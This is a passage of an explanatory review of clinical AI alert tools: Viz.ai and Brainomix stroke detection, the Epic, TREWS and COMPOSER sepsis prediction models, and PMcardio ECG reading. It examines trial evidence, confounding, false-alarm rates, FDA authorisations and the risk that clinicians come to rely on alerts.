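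The 11-minute reduction is much smaller than the 51 minutes in Viz.ai's own test. Before the alerts, the Houston teams took a median of only 85 minutes from the start of the scan to the start of the procedure, including preparing the patient and assembling the staff, so they can't usually have waited an hour for someone to notice the clot. The image analysis may not account for all of the 11 minutes. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues think the group chat may have let several teams prepare at once, and that staff may have worked faster because colleagues could see how each case was going.

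Patients did not clearly fare better. Three months later, 42% of those treated after the alerts began could live independently, compared with 32% before. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.3, with an interval from 0.42 to 4.0, which is compatible with either a large benefit or serious harm. If each minute saved adds 4.2 days of healthy life, saving 11 minutes would add about six and a half weeks per patient. That gain would be worthwhile, but far too small to detect in 243 people.

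Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the 11 minutes could hardly account for so large a drop, and the investigators had no clear explanation. Patients treated after the alerts began had somewhat fewer clots in the internal carotid artery, the main vessel supplying the front of the brain, and fewer serious bleeds, but neither difference was statistically significant.

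The trial measured the speed of treatment, but not how long anyone spent checking a scan or which screen they used. Because it included only people who had a thrombectomy, it could not show whether the alerts brought treatment to patients whom doctors would otherwise have missed. Sheth (2023), in *Effect Of Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection On Endovascular Therapy Treatment Rate*, tested this in a multi-centre cluster randomised trial and found no significant change in the share of patients treated. A modest increase remains possible, but on this evidence the software mainly helped doctors treat the same patients sooner.

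### A bigger saving in weaker data

TeleSpecialists, a company whose neurologists assess emergency patients by video, recorded 14,116 stroke consultations at 166 American facilities between December 2021 and March 2022. The median time from a patient's arrival to the neurologist's first contact with a thrombectomy specialist was 50 minutes at the 76 facilities with Viz.ai's software and 89.5 minutes at the other 90.

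The hospitals were not assigned the software, and those that had it differed from the others in other ways. Comprehensive stroke centres, which offer the most advanced care, accounted for 20% of consultations at hospitals with the software and none at the others. Ambulance crews had also warned the hospital in advance for 25% of patients at hospitals with the software, compared with 18% at the others. However, a gap of more than 30 minutes remained both among hospitals that could perform thrombectomy and among those that could not, so the mix of hospitals is unlikely to explain all of it.

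The figure of 14,116 also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The neurologists suspected a large clot in only 689 of these patients, and they had reason to call the specialist only for those. The study measured nothing after that call and did not record when a procedure began or how the patient fared.

Some of the time saved may have come from sending the images faster. The scan usually reached the neurologist's phone within four minutes with the software, while a technician otherwise had to reformat the images and send them by hand. A hospital could perhaps have automated that step without clot detection.

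The specialists accepted 42% of the suspected cases for thrombectomy at hospitals with the software and 50% elsewhere. Accepted cases made up 2.3% of all consultations at hospitals with the software and 2.1% elsewhere. The hospitals with the software thus had more suspected cases but sent only slightly more patients for treatment, which fits Sheth's result.

More recent publications mostly compare one hospital or network before and after it bought the software. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports faster treatment at a single centre, based on 84 patients before and 138 after. One author works for Viz.ai. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care*, a review from January 2026, describes a similar study of 262 patients in which procedures started 15 minutes sooner and transfers from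 smaller hospitals took 37 minutes less. These results agree with the Houston trial, but Akhter and colleagues' patients were treated over a four-year period, when the centre could have become faster for many other reasons.

### Brainomix in English hospitals

The largest evaluation was of a different product, Brainomix 360 Stroke. It checks the angiogram for blocked arteries and a plain CT scan for early damage, and lets a smaller hospital share the images with a thrombectomy centre in real time. Nagaratnam and colleagues followed its introduction in 26 English hospitals, including 20 primary stroke centres, which generally cannot perform thrombectomy. They did not separate output read on a phone from output read at a workstation.

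They compared the share of stroke patients who had a thrombectomy from January 2019 to February 2020 with the share from January 2022 to February 2023.

| | Thrombectomy before | Thrombectomy after | Hospitals with AI software before | Hospitals with AI software after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 evaluation hospitals | 2.3% | 4.6% | None | All |
| 81 other hospitals | 1.6% | 2.6% | 6% | 69% |

The thrombectomy rate doubled in the evaluation hospitals, but it also rose by more than 60% elsewhere as the procedure became more widely available and doctors offered it to more kinds of patient. If the rate in the evaluation hospitals had risen by the same proportion as elsewhere, it would have reached about 3.7%. The remaining 0.9 percentage points, or 9 patients in every 1,000, are a better estimate of what the software might have added.

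That estimate could be too low, because most of the other hospitals had bought similar software by the end. It could also be too high, because the 26 hospitals were not chosen at random and introducing the software brought training and attention to the whole stroke pathway. Four of the paper's authors work for Brainomix and hold share options, although an outside body and independent clinicians did the analysis.

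Nagaratnam and colleagues also compared patients within the 26 hospitals after the software arrived. Doctors used it for only 54% of patients, and 5.9% of those patients had a thrombectomy, compared with 3.4% of the rest. Among patients transferred from a primary centre for the procedure, the median stay at that centre was 128 minutes with the software and 192 minutes without it.

These differences are harder to trust. At some hospitals, doctors may have had to send scans to the software by hand, and they would have been more likely to do so for patients who already looked like candidates for thrombectomy. Patients whose doctors used the software did have more severe strokes and had been healthier beforehand. The odds of thrombectomy were 57% higher with the software after one method of adjusting for differences between the patients, and 29% higher after another.

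The thrombolysis figures also call for caution. Of the patients whose doctors used the software, 17.7% received the drug, compared with 9.0% of the others. Yet the overall thrombolysis rate across the evaluation hospitals fell from 15.0% to 13.2% after the hospitals introduced the software. The most likely explanation is that doctors tended to use the software on patients they were going to treat anyway.

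Outcomes differed little. At discharge, 47.1% of patients assessed with the software were independent, compared with 45.6% of the others, and 10.5% of each group died in hospital. Six-month results were available for fewer than a quarter of patients. According to NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025), all stroke centres in England received AI decision support in summer 2024, before these results appeared.

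### When no alert comes

The FDA's argument that a missed clot leaves the patient no worse off holds only if doctors behave as they would without the software. The agency had reason to doubt this by April 2022, when it warned health care providers in a letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), that some of them might not know that such software only prioritizes scans. A scan that the software does not flag may still show a clot, and relying on the software for a diagnosis could lead to injury or death.

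Suppose a neurologist who used to open every angiogram as soon as it was ready now waits for an alert on her phone. When none comes within ten minutes, she turns to another patient, and the clot goes unnoticed until the radiologist's report. She has made an error of omission, failing to act because no advice came. In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, the physician Vivek Bansal suggests that any over-reliance may come from teams trying to do the right thing for the patient with little time.

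Among TeleSpecialists' patients who had detailed scans at hospitals with the software, about 13% had a suspected large clot. Based on the accuracy figures from 2018, in 1,000 such patients the software would find 114 of 130 clots and raise about 90 false alerts, a positive predictive value of 56%. Of the 796 patients without an alert, 16 would have a clot, or one in 50.

The figure of one in 50 is an average over many patients with mild symptoms. If the examination suggests a 50% chance of a large clot, the chance without an alert is still 12%, or about one in eight. Examination results that suggest a large clot are common among patients who need a thrombectomy. In the Houston trial, 77% of those treated scored at least 5 on a bedside scale designed to predict large clots, so the team already had a reason to look at their scans at once.

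The calculation also holds only if the software could analyse the scan and checked the artery containing the clot. The 2018 version rejected scans with missing slices, metal artefacts or badly timed dye, and the specialist received no alert for those either. In its letter, the FDA tells doctors to find out which arteries their product covers. In *Automated detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions using Viz.ai software* (2022), Karamchandani, Helms and colleagues checked Viz LVO against neuroradiologists for clots in the internal carotid artery and the first segment of the middle cerebral artery. About a third of the patients treated in Houston had their clot outside those two locations.

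The safeguard for all of these patients is the radiologist who reads every scan, but how much this helps depends on how soon the scan is read. In Viz.ai's test, the radiologist's call came almost an hour after the scan on average. English primary stroke centres often have no specialist radiologist available in real time. Nagaratnam and colleagues found the strongest association between the software and thrombectomy at these same hospitals, so the places with the most to gain from the alerts may also take the longest to find a clot the software misses. TeleSpecialists' protocol did not depend on the radiologist's timing, because its neurologists urgently reviewed every scan, whether or not the software had flagged it.

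## Sepsis alerts and the clinician's confirmation

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It affects an estimated 48.9 million people a year and kills about 11 million, according to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024). Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids, which work better when started early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites a 4% rise in mortality for each hour of delay, while CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* says an hour's delay can reduce survival by 8%.

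No single test can confirm sepsis. Fever and a fast heart rate occur in many other illnesses, and a blood clot in the lungs, heart failure or alcohol withdrawal can look much like sepsis. The physician has to combine the examination, blood results and patient's history, and often starts treatment before being sure.

This uncertainty also affects research on the alerts. To decide which patients had sepsis, researchers usually apply the 2016 Sepsis-3 criteria, which require a suspected infection and a rise of at least 2 points in an organ failure score. Nobody can measure suspicion directly, so researchers infer it from what doctors ordered. Boussina and colleagues looked for a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) accepted a culture of any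 body fluid and two doses of antibiotics.

A septic patient whom nobody treats therefore doesn't count as a case, and the software's failure to flag that patient doesn't count as a miss. Conversely, an alert might lead a doctor to order precautionary cultures and antibiotics for a man whose kidneys are failing from dehydration. He would then meet the criteria, and the alert would count as correct. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) raise this problem in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, and Wong and colleagues concede that it may have inflated their own results. Physicians can better judge who had sepsis by reading each patient's notes afterwards, but doing so for 200,000 hospital stays is slow.

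### Three prediction systems

Epic Systems, which sells electronic records systems to hospitals, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, which added up weighted inputs to produce a risk score. The second version, from 2022, combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System. Bayesian Health, a company that grew out of that research, sells a commercial version. COMPOSER is a neural network built at the University of California San Diego.

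| | Epic, version 2 | TREWS, commercial version | COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Age, diagnoses, test results, vital signs, nurses' assessments, drugs, procedures | 115 items, including history, test results, vital signs, drugs and requests for specialist advice | Test results, vital signs, age, sex, other illnesses, drugs |
| New score | Every 15 minutes | Within an hour of new data | Every hour |
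| Threshold | Differs by hospital | A cut-off that turns on a "Sepsis Risk High" flag | Set to catch 80% of cases |
| Where the alert appears | Depends on the hospital | In the patient's record | In the record, when a nurse opens the chart |
| Response | Depends on the hospital | A clinician reviews the flag and the factors behind it | The nurse picks one of three replies |

These systems mainly show their alerts on the patient record screen, whereas Streams sent them straight to specialists' phones. COMPOSER's designers chose to alert nurses because nurses open charts often, while an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients and not have the right chart open. The alert lists the main reasons for the score. The nurse can answer that she suspects no infection, that treatment or tests are already under way, or that she will notify the physician immediately, in which case she can message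 the physician from the same window. The physician then hears of the risk from a colleague who knows the patient and has already considered the alert.

COMPOSER also compares each new patient with those in its training data and labels unfamiliar cases indeterminate instead of making a prediction (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*). This reduces false alarms, by 75% in earlier tests, but patients with an indeterminate result get no warning.

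### The Epic model outside the company's tests

Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the first version of Epic's sepsis model by 2021, when Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of it. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* gives the model's results across 38,455 hospital stays as 33% sensitivity, 83% specificity and 12% positive predictive value. At these rates, about 18% of patients triggered an alert, staff had to assess about eight of them to find one with sepsis, and the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases.

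Other research suggests that even the correct alerts often came late. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases over the whole hospital stay. This fell to 63% with only the data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with only the data from before they ordered a blood culture. The 87% is probably the chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it, since the model missed too many cases for it to be sensitivity at the usual threshold. Random guessing would give 50% on that measure, so before a doctor ordered the culture, the model would have barely distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it.

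The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, which helps explain the drop. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and the software then alerts her to the sepsis she already suspects. In a retrospective study of the whole stay, that alert counts as a success. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

The second version outperformed the first at all four health systems where Wong and colleagues tested it, on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At those thresholds, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The share of patients flagged, calculated from their figures, ranged from about 5% at MetroHealth in Cleveland to 19% at Michigan. The threshold was a score of 14 out of 100 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta,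 so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

The workload depends heavily on what counts as a correct alert.

| Sepsis begins | Alerts to assess for each correct one |
|---|---|
| At any later time in the stay | 4 to 8 |
| Within 12 hours | 21 to 35 |
| Within 4 hours | 24 to 69 |

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found the same gap, with a predictive value of 14.5% per patient but about 4% per prediction, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. Nurses respond to individual alerts, so the per-prediction figures better reflect their experience. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours would considerably reduce the number of alerts, but Wong and colleagues found that most of the remaining ones would still be false.

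The 60% sensitivity figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if a blood count isn't ready, and 30% of Michigan's septic patients met the sepsis criteria in that window. If the model caught 60% of the rest, it gave a usable warning for about 42% of all septic patients there.

However, the second version does seem to detect signs of sepsis before doctors do. When Wong and colleagues counted only the scores recorded before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or lactate (a blood test for poor oxygen supply to the tissues), accuracy fell only slightly. Correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those orders, depending on the site. That is usually enough time for a physician to examine the patient and check the data behind the alert. The study did not measure whether anyone used the time or whether patients fared better. By August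 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 health care organisations still had the first.

### What a confirmed alert meant in the TREWS study

TREWS replaced a simpler alert at one of its hospitals. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes the earlier alert as a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met two criteria for inflammation and one for organ dysfunction. TREWS prompted clinicians to assess each alert and record whether they agreed.

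Adams and colleagues (2022) used those responses to study outcomes among 590,736 patients at five hospitals. They focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone gave antibiotics, which excludes many alerts that merely followed a doctor's decision to treat. After adjustment for severity and other differences, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the other patients (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). Among patients the system also marked as high risk, the difference was 4.5 points (Medical Xpress, 2022). Several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health.

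This study was not randomised, although *When the algorithm passes the test* calls it a trial. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, and clinicians decided which alerts to confirm quickly. The patients whose alerts they confirmed quickly may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Suppose 1,000 septic patients trigger an alert, and confirming the alert early has no effect on whether any of them survives. The signs are clear in 600 of them. Doctors confirm 80% of these alerts promptly, and 12% of the patients die. In the other 400 the signs are confusing, perhaps because the patient also has heart failure. Doctors confirm only 40% of these alerts promptly, and 20% of the patients die.

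| | Confirmed within three hours | Confirmed later or never |
|---|---|---|
| Clear signs | 480 patients, 58 deaths | 120 patients, 14 deaths |
| Confusing signs | 160 patients, 32 deaths | 240 patients, 48 deaths |
| All | 640 patients, 90 deaths (14%) | 360 patients, 62 deaths (17%) |

In this example, prompt confirmation appears to save about 3 patients in 100 but actually saves none. Adams and colleagues could adjust for differences in blood pressure or laboratory results, but not for what a doctor noticed at the bedside and never wrote down. Confirmation may also be late because the department is crowded, and antibiotics and scans are late too. If doctors respond fastest to the patients most likely to die, the bias could run the other way, and the true benefit would be larger than 3.3 percentage points.

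The study also had no comparison group without TREWS. Even if confirming alerts promptly saves lives, a hospital that buys the software can't count on its staff to do so.

### COMPOSER before and after

Boussina and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing all septic patients before and after COMPOSER was introduced in two San Diego emergency departments in December 2022. The comparison included 5,065 patients from the 23 months before and 1,152 from the five months after. Nurses received about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse, and closed only 5.9% without replying. They said they would notify the physician immediately in response to over half of the alerts.

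Mortality after the launch was 9.5%. A statistical model based on the earlier period, adjusted for season and patient mix, predicted 11.4% without COMPOSER. Boussina and colleagues report the difference as a reduction of 1.9 percentage points (0.3 to 3.5), or 22 lives. But mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the reduction depends on a predicted rise that did not happen. The prediction is reasonable because septic patients do worse in winter and the five months began in December.

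The estimate of 22 lives saved also looks high given the number of alerts. The departments had about 1,120 alerts in the whole period. If one in five was correct, as in earlier tests at the same threshold, the alerts identified about 225 septic patients. At the predicted death rate, about 26 of them would have died, so the alerts would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths to save 22 lives. Perhaps more of the alerts were correct in practice, or the training that came with COMPOSER improved care for patients who never had an alert. The estimate may also be too high.

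The alerts may also have changed which patients were counted as septic. The departments recorded 7.2 septic patients a day before the launch and 7.9 after. If the alerts led doctors to treat more mild infections, the death rate would fall even if the number of deaths stayed the same. But winter could also explain the increase, and the patients' median organ-failure score was the same in both periods, which counts against a shift toward milder cases.

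Mortality improved significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Staff completed the recommended set of early sepsis treatments and tests for 53.4% of patients, about 5 percentage points more than predicted, and an alert could plausibly help in this way. Boussina and colleagues did not examine what happened to patients without sepsis, some of whom may have received antibiotics they didn't need.

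### Randomised evidence

The largest randomised trial, SCREEN, avoided relying on an uncertain sepsis label or on clinicians' choice to confirm an alert. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) sets out the plan for the trial, which ran on 45 wards of five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* explains that five more wards switched on the alert every two months, in random order. The software ran on every ward from the start, but treating teams could not see its alerts until their ward's turn came. The main outcome was death in hospital from any cause within 90 days, so nobody had to decide who had sepsis.

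Arabi and colleagues published the results in *JAMA* in December 2024. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of death was 15% lower on wards with visible alerts (adjusted relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93). Patients on those wards were more likely to have their lactate measured and to receive extra fluids soon after an alert. They also had more emergency resuscitation calls, more new dialysis and more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often causes illness after antibiotic treatment. Some wards took in COVID-19 patients during the trial, which complicates comparisons between earlier and later months.

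SCREEN's alert used a bedside rule rather than a trained model. The rule is met when a patient has at least two of low blood pressure, fast breathing and an altered mental state, which a nurse or doctor can check in seconds. The best evidence that sepsis alerts save lives therefore comes from a rule far simpler than the Epic, TREWS or COMPOSER models, and nobody has shown in a trial of similar size that a more accurate model would save more lives.

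Randomised trials of trained models have been smaller. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of septic patients in a Thai emergency department received antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% without it. Only three of the 11 studies in that review assessed care or outcomes rather than accuracy alone. Boussina and colleagues describe a trial of 142 patients in which a machine-learning alert reduced deaths in hospital, and a single-centre trial of the first version of Epic's sepsis model in which patients spent more days alive and out of hospital. In the Epic trial, warnings went to pharmacists as well as the treating clinicians, which may have contributed as much to the result as the score did. The trial is worth repeating because the first version had poor accuracy elsewhere.

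The main 2026 publications on Epic's second version measure accuracy, which leaves its effect on survival unknown.

### What the FDA has authorised

By mid-June 2026, the FDA had authorised two products as software that helps to predict or diagnose sepsis, according to Innolitics' *SAK · Software Device To Aid In The Prediction Or Diagnosis Of Sepsis*. Neither Epic's model nor COMPOSER is on the list. (The FDA has also cleared laboratory tests, such as IntelliSep, which measures how white blood cells change shape in patients with suspected sepsis. The FDA (2025) cleared a modified cartridge for it that November.)

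In April 2024, the FDA authorised the first of the two, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore (FDA, 2024). It uses up to 22 inputs to place a patient in one of four risk groups. The software makes a single prediction, and only after a clinician has suspected sepsis and ordered a blood culture, so it helps the clinician assess an existing suspicion.

The second is Bayesian Health's flag, which the FDA (2026) cleared on 30 April. It monitors all adult patients throughout their stay, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. The company tested it on 7,732 visits to four hospitals, and physicians reviewed every case that a computer could not clearly rule out. The flag caught 79.4% of septic patients (95% confidence interval 74.2 to 84.6). The test required the lower end of that interval to be above 80%, so the flag did not meet the criterion. The FDA still accepted it as substantially equivalent to ImmunoScore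 based on all the evidence, including that the flag's patients were much less likely to have sepsis than ImmunoScore's.

Of 1,895 flags, 221 (11.7%) were correct. The rate per patient was higher, as about 19% of patients flagged at least once had sepsis that the software detected in time to count.

The FDA's summary doesn't establish the company's claim, reported by CIDRAP, that this is the first cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it. A flag counted as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis, and the summary doesn't compare the timing of flags with when doctors first suspected it. The device's inputs also include drugs, procedures and requests for specialist advice, which can show that a doctor is already worried.

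### Is confirming an alert a diagnosis?

Whether confirming an alert amounts to a diagnosis depends on what the clinician does beforehand. A nurse who responds to a COMPOSER alert by saying she will notify the physician has passed on a concern, and the physician still has to find out whether the patient is infected, where, and with what. A physician who confirms a TREWS alert after examining the patient and looking for other causes has made at least a provisional diagnosis of sepsis. If the physician confirms it from the on-screen summary alone, the record shows the same response, but the physician has not made a diagnosis. Adams and colleagues' three-hour limit was based on when clinicians responded, which is little evidence of how carefully they had checked.

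Physicians asked to confirm sepsis alerts can also reject correct ones. *Sepsis Alerts in Emergency Departments* describes a study of 84 patients aged 70 or over in which an attending physician reviewed each electronic alert. Specificity rose from 78.0% to 97.6% because the physicians removed most of the false alarms. But sensitivity fell from 33.3% to 10.7%, so they also rejected about two thirds of the correct alerts. The study is too small to give a reliable rate, but a hospital that acts only on confirmed alerts should expect to miss some sepsis cases that the alerts had correctly flagged.

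COMPOSER's developers have since given the software a larger part in diagnosis. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) describes a version in which a language model evaluates 19 possible conditions when the risk score falls in an uncertain range. These include severe sepsis and illnesses that resemble it, such as heart failure or a clot in the lungs. This is closer to how a physician reasons, but a physician reading the result may stop looking for other causes once one of the 19 seems to fit.

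An alert that arrives after the physician suspects sepsis can't speed up recognition. It might remind staff of a missed step, such as a second lactate test, but COMPOSER's designers evidently saw little value in such reminders, because they blocked alerts for patients already being treated for sepsis.

A late alert can also mislead. Suppose a doctor thinks sepsis is possible but unlikely, and orders antibiotics to be safe. If the model uses that order as an input, the score rises and an alert appears. She may take the alert as a second opinion and stop considering other diagnoses, such as a clot in the lungs, even though the alert partly reflects her own suspicion. To judge it, she would need to know what the score was before she placed the order.

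## AI readings of electrocardiograms on the physician's phone

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. Each heartbeat starts with an electrical signal that spreads through the muscle and makes it contract. Ten electrodes on the chest and limbs pick up the changing voltage, and the machine draws it as twelve lines, called leads, which show the heart from different angles. Wearable rhythm monitors record fewer leads. For each beat, a small wave shows the signal crossing the upper chambers, a tall spike shows it crossing the lower ones, and a final wave shows the muscle recovering.

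The line between the spike and the final wave, called the ST segment, is normally flat. If a clot blocks a coronary artery, the muscle beyond it starts to die, and the ST segment often rises in the leads that face the damage. A heart attack with this rise is called an ST-elevation myocardial infarction, or STEMI. A cardiologist treats it by passing a thin tube to the heart and opening the artery with a small balloon. As with stroke, earlier treatment saves more tissue.

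### How a network learns to read a tracing

Developers train a neural network on thousands of old tracings, each labelled with a known fact about the patient. The network uses adjustable weights to combine the voltages in a tracing into a single number. An algorithm compares that number with the label, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process many times. Developers don't have to define features such as the ST segment for the network.

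The label determines what the network predicts. A network learns to detect blockages if the label records whether an angiogram, an X-ray of the coronary arteries, showed one, and much the same training produces a risk of death if the label records when the patient died. Other networks estimate from the ECG whether the heart pumps weakly, and *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* describes their accuracy at this task as high. Hodson (2026) reports in *FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs* that in August 2026 the FDA cleared a network that looks for signs of high pressure in the arteries of the lungs.

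When an AI reports that an artery looks blocked, the physician can examine the ST segments and agree or disagree, but a prediction that the patient has a high risk of dying can't be checked by looking at the tracing.

### An app that reads a photographed tracing

PMcardio is a phone app made by Powerful Medical. A clinician photographs a twelve-lead ECG, and the app returns a reading in under five seconds, according to Powerful Medical's *AI-Enabled ECG Analysis Improves Diagnostic Accuracy and Reduces False STEMI Activations* (2025). Its network for detecting blocked arteries, called Queen of Hearts, can display a heatmap of the parts of the tracing that contributed most to its output.

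Queen of Hearts is small by current standards, with about 210,000 weights. *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* explains that the model scores each tracing from 0 to 1 and that its developers set the main threshold at about 0.11. In their test on 2,222 patients, the model detected 80.6% of blocked arteries, compared with 73.0% for ECG specialists and 32.5% for the standard criteria, which rely on a measured rise in the ST segment. The model's specificity was 93.7%, slightly lower than the specialists' 95.7%.

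The physician holding the phone usually has both the tracing and the patient at hand, and so can check the AI's reading against the tracing and examine the patient. Time is short, however, because if the artery is blocked, the physician has to activate the catheterisation laboratory, summoning the team that will open it. The angiogram then shows whether the reading was right, but by then the patient is already having an invasive procedure.

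### The study of emergency activations

The best-known test of Queen of Hearts used the records of 1,032 patients for whom hospitals in Boston, Sacramento and Houston had activated the laboratory between January 2020 and May 2024. Angiograms and blood tests confirmed a STEMI in 601 of them. The software identified 92% of these cases from the first tracing, compared with 71% for the hospitals' standard triage. The false activation rate was 42% with standard triage and would have been 8% with the software. The main results appear in the American College of Cardiology's *AI-Based ECG Analysis Significantly Improves STEMI Detection, Reduces False Activations* (2025).

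The 8% false-alarm figure is hard to reconcile with the software's specificity of 81%. With that specificity, the software would have wrongly flagged 19% of the 431 patients without a STEMI, or about 82 people. That is 8% of all 1,032 patients, but if the 8% refers only to the 431, there were about 34 false alarms. If there were 82, about one in eight of the software's alerts would have been wrong, which is still far better than the hospitals did.

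The choice of patients matters more, because the study included only people for whom staff had already called the team. It left out everyone whose chest pain staff had correctly judged to need no emergency procedure, so it doesn't show how many of them the software would have flagged. It also left out patients whose blocked artery staff missed.

No physician saw the software's readings at the time, so *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection*, a 2026 review, describes the gains as modelled rather than observed. A physician who saw a reassuring reading might have cancelled an activation. The software missed about 48 of the 601 heart attacks on the first tracing, and staff had activated the laboratory for all of those patients.

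Aggarwal (2025) reports in *AI-Powered ECG Interpretation Found Better than Standard ECG in Acute MI* that Powerful Medical supported the study. The study's first author, Robert Herman, is the company's co-founder and chief medical officer.

### Ordinary chest pain

The Swedish study *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* tested Queen of Hearts in conditions closer to everyday use, applying it to the records of 24,511 consecutive emergency department patients with chest pain. Of these patients, 467 (1.9%) had a blocked artery. The software detected 52% of them, compared with 23% for the standard criteria. Among flagged patients, 51% of those flagged by the software had a blockage, compared with 17% of those flagged by the standard criteria.

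The software roughly doubled the number of blockages found and more than halved the false alarms, but it still missed about 224 patients. The drop from 92% to 52% is probably due in large part to differences between the patients in each study. The study excluded patients whom ambulance crews in Sweden took straight to the coronary care unit, which would have removed many of the most obvious heart attacks.

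NDTV's *AI-Based ECG Analysis Shows Higher Accuracy In Identifying Occlusive Heart Attack* reports on an Italian study of 1,490 patients whose first tracing showed no ST elevation. A smartphone algorithm flagged 108 of them, 91 correctly, and missed 27 patients with blockages. The article gives an accuracy of 84% for the software and 42% for human readers, but these look like positive predictive values. The 84% is 91 of the 108 flagged patients, and the 42% matches all 118 blockages divided by the 283 patients whom doctors sent for an angiogram. Doctors also used blood results and symptoms when ordering that test, so the 42% is a poor measure of how well they read the ECG.

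*Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* found that software in a Korean emergency department detected 96.7% of STEMIs, while physicians alone detected 68.3%. However, the physicians had higher specificity, at 84.5% compared with the software's 75.9%.

### Time to opening the artery

ARISE, a randomised trial in Taiwan, tested whether AI readings led to faster treatment of STEMI. It enrolled 43,234 patients, according to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, but very few needed an artery opened. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* gives a median time from arrival to balloon of 82 minutes for 77 patients in the AI group and 96 minutes for 68 in the control group. The investigators did not analyse all patients in their assigned groups, which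 could have favoured the software.

The same review reports lower odds of cardiac death in the AI group (odds ratio 0.73, p = 0.029) and suggests that more consistent treatment times contributed. That is unlikely. A difference of this size could not reach statistical significance in 145 patients, so it must come from the much larger group, most of whom had no STEMI. Opening 77 arteries 14 minutes sooner could hardly have changed the death rate in that larger group.

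A larger trial of blocked arteries, DIFOCCULT-3, enrolled 6,007 patients in Turkey. On some days the cardiologists on duty followed the usual ST-elevation rules, and on others they looked for a blocked artery using their own judgement, AI readings of the ECG and a bedside ultrasound scan. *The new occlusive/non-occlusive MI paradigm* (2026) reports that the second approach identified 63.7% of patients who had a blocked artery without ST elevation, while the guidelines' high-risk criteria identified 7.1%. The second approach had lower specificity, 79.9% against 96.4%. Because the cardiologists combined the three methods, the trial can't show how much the AI readings added. The trial's main outcome is death or readmission within a year. Powerful Medical says the AI-guided approach sped up treatment by as much as five hours.

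### Regulatory status

PMcardio is certified in the European Union as a Class IIb device, the second-highest of four risk classes. In September 2026, Powerful Medical (2026) announced that the FDA had authorised Queen of Hearts through its De Novo route, which is for devices with no equivalent on the market. The company says the software identifies findings that suggest an urgent heart attack and notifies clinicians. Later that month the company agreed to build it into a system for ambulance monitors, so that paramedics would get the reading before deciding where to take the patient.

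### A text message about the risk of death

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest trial of an output that physicians cannot check. The software did not give a diagnosis. The trial randomised 15,965 individual patients at two hospitals in Taiwan, rather than the 39 physicians treating them, so a physician could have patients in both groups. Patients did not know which group they were in.

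When a patient in the alert group had an ECG, the network estimated the risk of death and put a report in the electronic record. If the score was higher than 95% of those in an earlier reference population, the physician also received a warning, which Patient Safety Learning describes as a text message. About 10% of patients in the emergency department and on the wards scored above this threshold, because patients there were sicker than the reference population. The physician could then examine the patient, order tests or arrange closer monitoring. These steps were rarely needed within minutes, unlike activating the catheterisation laboratory.

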